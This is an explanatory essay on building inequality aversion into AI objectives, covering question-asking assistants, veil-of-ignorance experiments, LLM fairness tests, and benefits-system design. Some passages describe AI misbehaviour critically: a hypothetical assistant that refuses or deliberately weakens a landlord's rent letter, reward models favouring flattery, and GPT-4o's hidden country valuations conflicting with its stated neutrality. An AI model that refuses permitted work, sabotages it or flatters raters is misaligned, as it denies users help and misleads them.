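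Suppose there are eight choices, and 90 per cent of users want "yes" to all of them while 10 per cent want "no" to all of them. An assistant that always guesses "yes" without asking gives the majority a utility of 8 and the minority zero, for an average of 7.2. Asking one question would reveal which group a user is in and give everyone a utility of 7. An assistant that maximises average utility therefore doesn't ask, and the minority gets a useless plan. An assistant that maximises the isoelastic function instead should ask if γ is above about 0.21.

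Park and colleagues find that a higher γ doesn't always call for more questions. In their model, users also differ at random from the typical member of their type. As γ rises from zero, the best number of questions can increase at first, but it eventually falls back to zero. There is always someone for whom every guess is wrong, and that person's utility is zero however many questions the assistant asks, because the burden of answering each question cancels the benefit. At very high γ, the assistant should therefore minimize the number of people for whom every guess is wrong.

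The result depends on how much of a burden each question is to the user. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and the assistant tried to identify each person's top two. They set the burden of a question at 0.3 instead of 1. The best number of questions then rose from 4 at γ = 0 to 9 at γ = 5 and all 10 at γ = 10. When questions are less burdensome, even the person with the most unusual tastes benefits from answering them. A developer therefore needs to know how much users mind being asked, and users who find typing difficult may mind more than others.

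### What these utilities measure

The γ in these systems applies to whatever the developer calls utility, which is usually much narrower than well-being. Ding and colleagues use the accuracy of a person's predicted ratings, and Park and colleagues use the number of correct choices minus the number of questions. If a rater prefers a flattering answer to a more helpful one, even an accurate reward model would score the flattering answer higher, and raising γ would only distribute flattering answers more evenly across people.

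Methods such as maximin training protect the least satisfied group of raters, who aren't necessarily badly off. A wealthy lawyer with unusual tastes may belong to that group, while someone earning $25,000 a year with ordinary tastes is in the majority. Maximin training would then favour the lawyer. To give priority to people with low well-being, a developer would need information about their lives that ratings don't contain.

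The largest omission is people who never use the system. Chen and Hooker say that a lender's welfare function might include the bank, its shareholders and the wider community, but for simplicity they count only the applicants. Chatbot developers usually have ratings only from people who give feedback. If only the winners in the running example use the AI service, leaving out the losers has the same effect as ignoring people abroad in an appraisal. The service then passes even under maximin, the most inequality-averse objective, because the losers' losses aren't in the data.

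## Whether AI systems should carry a fixed distributional weight

A developer who can build inequality aversion into an objective still has to decide whether to apply one value of ε or γ to everyone the system affects. The answer depends heavily on what the system does, because software that allocates benefits for a public agency raises different problems from a general assistant that millions of people use for everyday tasks.

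### The case for building a weight in

The argument starts from the claim that any objective affecting several people already weighs them against each other. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat the design of AI systems as a problem of *social choice*, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. They cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about rankings of risky options. If a ranking follows the standard rules of rational choice, and treats two options as equal whenever everyone affected is indifferent between them, it must be equivalent to ranking the options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. A developer who accepts these conditions is therefore using weights, even if they are unstated. A system that makes inconsistent choices may have no single set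 of weights, though each of its decisions still favours someone.

The next premise is that an unstated weight is usually an equal weight on every dollar or every rating, as in an unweighted appraisal or a chatbot trained on pooled ratings. Unstated weights can also be ones that a developer would be very unlikely to choose on purpose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used language models' choices to estimate how they trade off the lives of people in different countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o put a significantly lower value on lives in the United States than in China, and a lower value on lives in China than in Pakistan. When asked directly, the same model may answer that it favours no country.

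If some weight is unavoidable, it seems better to state it so that people can inspect it and object. A claimant who learns that a benefits system uses an ε of 1.3 can work out what that implies and argue for another value, which they couldn't do if their score came from an unexplained model.

This is a strong argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose the weight or that the weight should never change. Publishing an ε of zero would provide that disclosure just as well as publishing an ε of 1.3.

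### The case against

Reasonable people disagree about more than the value of ε, which surveys put anywhere from about 0.1 to above 3. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, review surveys and laboratory experiments and conclude that a large share of people reject the Pigou-Dalton principle, so they don't always see a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as an improvement. People also care about why incomes differ. Someone who thinks a neighbour deserves a higher income for working longer hours can't express this view through any value of ε, because the formula uses only income.

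A developer also seems to lack the standing to choose a weight for millions of people, and leaving ε at zero would be such a choice too. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, argue that developers shouldn't favour some values over others because of their own preferences or moral beliefs.

Followers of the philosopher John Rawls disagree about whether his principles of justice apply to companies. As *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains, some apply them only to institutions that can legally coerce people, while others look at how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. The second view might cover the developer of a widely used AI system. That would give the company a duty to act justly, but not the authority to decide for everyone else what justice requires.

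A badly chosen exponent in national software also affects every claimant in the same direction, so the errors don't average out, whereas a caseworker with eccentric views affects only one office. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry that language models could reject the same allocations everywhere if many systems inherit one rule. Scale is therefore a good reason to monitor a weight closely, but it isn't a decisive reason to have none, because an agency can change one number much faster than it can retrain thousands of caseworkers.

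The most serious objection to a weight in a general assistant is that it could make the assistant work against its users. Suppose a landlord with an income of $100,000 asks for a letter raising the rent by $100 a year for a tenant on $25,000. The increase only transfers money, so the unweighted total is zero. The weighted total is −$300 at ε = 1 and negative at every positive ε. An assistant that maximised the weighted total would refuse to write the letter or deliberately write a weak one. If the tenant asked for help instead, it would push for the largest rent cut it could get, whatever the merits, until the two incomes were equal. Taxes also take money from landlords, but landlords can vote on tax laws and challenge them in court.

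### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

If developers shouldn't choose the weight themselves, they could look for a fair procedure for setting it. Rawls proposed that people should choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own position in it. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, ran five online studies testing this idea on principles for an AI assistant.

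Each participant joined a group with three other players, who appeared to be people but were controlled by computer programs. Players earned a bonus for harvesting trees, and some had much denser fields than others. The participant chose one of two principles for an AI that would help with the harvest: help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had dense fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the rest chose behind the veil, without knowing theirs.

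The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels said only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

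For example, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise the share of people making this choice from 50 to 72 per cent. The 9.3 estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide.

After the game, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a selfish reason to switch. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a reason to switch, only about 30 per cent kept their principle, whether or not they had chosen it behind the veil.

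Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5 per cent for political views. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice they made on other grounds.

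The fifth study is a reason for caution because the veil had no significant effect when the descriptions were removed. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), DeepMind's account of the research, nevertheless describes the preference for helping the disadvantaged as consistent across all five versions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need principles in words to reason about them morally. The words "most disadvantaged" may also have made one option sound like the right answer.

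These experiments can't supply a value of γ because they offered only two extremes. People choose differently when they have more options. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, in which 34 groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income behind a veil of ignorance. Only one group chose to maximise the lowest income, and one chose to maximise the average. Twenty-three chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. No single ε matches that compromise, which works like sufficientism applied to income.

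Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents, and 29 of 33 chose the same compromise. But the result depended on the model and the language. Fourteen of 33 groups running on Chinese models chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with four of 33 on American models. When the agents were described in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four in English. Developers therefore can't use AI agents as a substitute for asking people.

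According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, people also choose differently behind a veil than they do as planners for others. An agency that allocates benefits is a planner. The veil experiments suggest that many people would accept an AI that gives some priority to the worse off, and would keep accepting it when it no longer helped them, but they don't show how much priority it should give.

### How language models divide things

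A developer might hope that language models have already absorbed a reasonable weight from human writing. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested this with ten problems from a 2007 study of people. Each problem involved dividing a few items, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division, 100 times per problem.

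In one problem, three people share three items and 5 units of money. The first person values the items at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If the first person gets the first item, the second gets the second item and the money, and the third gets the third item, everyone ends up with 45. About 55 per cent of human answers gave this division, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's and 2 per cent of Gemini's. Claude and Llama never gave it. The equal division totals 135. The largest possible total is 140, but the most equal way to reach it gives the three people 5, 40 and 95. If these numbers measure well-being, the equal division is better at any γ above about 0.1.

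Hosseini and Khanna conclude that the models tolerate more inequality than people do. That describes the answers accurately, but most of the other problems don't measure γ well, because perfect equality was wasteful in them. In one of the paper's examples, giving two people 35 each requires leaving an item unused, while another division gives them 45 and 65. The isoelastic function prefers 45 and 65 at every γ, so choosing the equal division is levelling down.

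Some of the models also seem to have missed equal divisions more because they couldn't find them than because they gave equality little weight. When GPT-4o and Claude could pick from a list of divisions, they usually picked the perfectly equal one, while Gemini and Llama almost never did. The models' explanations showed that they often gave each item in turn to whoever valued it most, which rarely produces an equal division.

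Results from newer tests are mixed. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, assign tasks to 12 smaller models of differing ability. They measured fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each smaller model received, and efficiency as success relative to cost.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
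|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best combined score of the 20) | 0.59 | 54 |
| GPT-5 (lowest combined score) | 0.42 | 44 |
| Whoever has performed best | 0.25 | 122 |

Shi and colleagues call most of the models utilitarian, but GPT-5 was only about 14 per cent more efficient than the fairest rule, and a competent utilitarian would have done far better. They found that leading models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their performance. Much of the inequality therefore came from poor judgement. Promising the models rewards for fairness, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised their fairness scores by 0.08 on average.

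Models can also be stricter than people about whether their own share is fair. Han and colleagues asked several models and 150 people to judge whether their own share of a treasure was acceptable. When everyone's share was visible, people accepted 86 per cent of shares that met one of three common standards of fairness, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 19 per cent. But most of the models never made a swap that helped someone else and left themselves worse off, whereas many people did.

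In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models punished unfair splits more often than people did, and their punishment rose sharply when a split moved from 15:15 to 16:14. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, Google's Gemma accepted any offer above zero and tended not to keep more than its share.

These results are hard to combine into one parameter because a model's behaviour depends on its role. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that the preferences models show in standard economic tests don't consistently predict what they do in games where their own gain conflicts with the group's. Behaviour in one such game better predicted behaviour in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries change with the setting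 in which a developer uses the models.

Instructions don't reliably fix the problem. When Hosseini and Khanna told models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o did so in about 17 per cent of its answers and the other models almost never did. An agency that wants a particular ε should put it in ordinary code that calculates each option's score, though it could still use a language model to read applications.

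### Choosing a weight for a benefits system

Suppose an agency's software can choose among four plans for assigning places on training courses. The table shows how much each plan raises the yearly income of people in two groups of equal size, those on $10,000 and those on $20,000. The last four columns give the sum of the weighted gains for one person from each group, where a $1 gain to a person on $20,000 counts as $1.

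| Plan | Gain on $10,000 | Gain on $20,000 | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $400 | $400 | $800 | $1,200 | $1,531 | $2,000 |
| Earnings first | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,400 | $1,566 | $1,800 |
| Mixed | $450 | $550 | $1,000 | $1,450 | $1,823 | $2,350 |
| Need first | $600 | $100 | $700 | $1,300 | $1,797 | $2,500 |

The agency could publish this table and let officials choose. The earnings-first plan is best when ε is below about 0.85, the need-first plan when ε is above about 1.58, and the mixed plan in between. Officials who disagree about whether ε is 1 or 1.5 can still agree on the mixed plan. This approach suits a benefits system because the agency chooses a plan once and then applies it to thousands of people.

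A rule that no group may end up worse off would also select the mixed plan, since each of the other two new plans takes money from one group. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build such limits into a system by maximising total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. The rule's weakness is that it favours the agency's current plan. If that were the earnings-first plan, every alternative would cost the people on $20,000 at least $400 each, so the agency would have to keep it however poor the other group was.

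The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued in 2019 that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't merge everything into one objective. He cited theorems in ethics proving that no formula for scoring how good an outcome is for a population can satisfy all of several principles that most people find compelling. He suggested making systems uncertain about their objectives instead, for example by letting them leave some pairs of options unranked.

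The agency could do this by accepting a comparison only if it holds for every ε from 0.5 to 2. The software would then reject the current plan, because the mixed plan is better for both groups, and sensibly leave officials to choose among the other three. The theorems matter less here because they mostly concern populations of different sizes, and a training scheme doesn't change who exists. For a fixed population, the isoelastic function satisfies the Pareto principle, Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity. Disagreement about ε is a better reason than the theorems for leaving the options unranked.

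Unranked options have a cost, too. Until officials decide, the current plan continues, although everyone would gain from switching to the mixed one.

If ε varied between programmes, an agency could account for their different purposes, but manipulation would also be easier. An official who prefers the earnings-first plan could use 0.8, one who prefers the mixed plan could use 0.9, and both values would look reasonable. An agency that varies ε should publish each value, with reasons, before it sees which plan ranks first.

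A benefits system is a good place for an explicit weight because the agency usually has income data and a legal mandate to redistribute, and claimants can appeal. But the agency or the legislature should set the value, and the developer should make it easy to change.

### Choosing a rule for a general assistant

A general assistant has none of these advantages. It rarely knows the incomes of the people its answers affect, and no official can review a table of options for each of millions of conversations. It can still give the landlord relevant information before writing the letter, for example that the tenant may struggle to pay and that a smaller increase would avoid the cost of finding someone new.

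The rule against making any group worse off works better if it covers only users. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) say that an assistant achieves *uplift* if every type of user does better on average with it than alone. The assistant doesn't have to share a user's preferences. In their example, Alice picks the best of three routes 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the second-best by mistake. If an app shows her only the best and worst routes, she chooses correctly every time. Uplift is harder to achieve when users vary, and sometimes only an assistant that adds randomness to its suggestions can achieve it.

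Extending the rule to everyone would prohibit much of what people use assistants for. A better job application lowers the other applicants' chances, and a good negotiating letter leaves the person who receives it with worse terms. Limits on fraud, threats and deception protect these people without requiring the assistant to compare incomes.

Keeping objectives separate helps when a user wants advice. An assistant can explain, for example, that one charity helps more people and another helps poorer people, and leave the choice to the donor. It helps less when the assistant must either write the landlord's letter or refuse.

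Varying the weight by use suits an assistant best. The assistant should apply no income weight when it helps with a user's private business. When a public agency uses the same assistant to help rank applications, the agency can supply its own ε through a separate formula. The developer still makes distributional choices, such as what to charge, which languages to support and whose ratings to collect. Testing for uplift in each income group would show whether those choices leave poorer users behind.

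### What AI companies promise

The field's early statements of principle made broad promises of shared benefit. *AI4People* compares several of them, including the Asilomar Principles, which call for "shared benefit" and "shared prosperity". Another is a pledge by the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies, to respect the interests of all parties. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to using its influence over advanced AI "for the benefit of all". Gabriel and McKee write of building AI systems that "benefit everyone".

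These phrases can be interpreted in several ways. If benefiting everyone means that nobody loses, the AI service in the running example fails that standard. If it means that total gains exceed total losses, the service passes. If it means giving priority to the worse off, whether the service passes depends on ε. None of these statements gives a distributional weight or a rule for compensating people who lose.

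DeepMind's research comes closest to a distributional principle. Gabriel and McKee suggest the veil of ignorance as a possible starting point for choosing principles, but they don't say that DeepMind's own products follow the principle most participants preferred behind the veil.

It is defensible not to publish an ε for a general assistant, since the assistant shouldn't apply one to its users' affairs. But the promise of shared benefit is about the company's whole effect on society, and a company could make that promise much more specific. It could say whether "everyone" includes people who never use its products, and whether it expects each income group to gain or only the population as a whole. If it promised that each income group would gain, outsiders could check this against data on household incomes.
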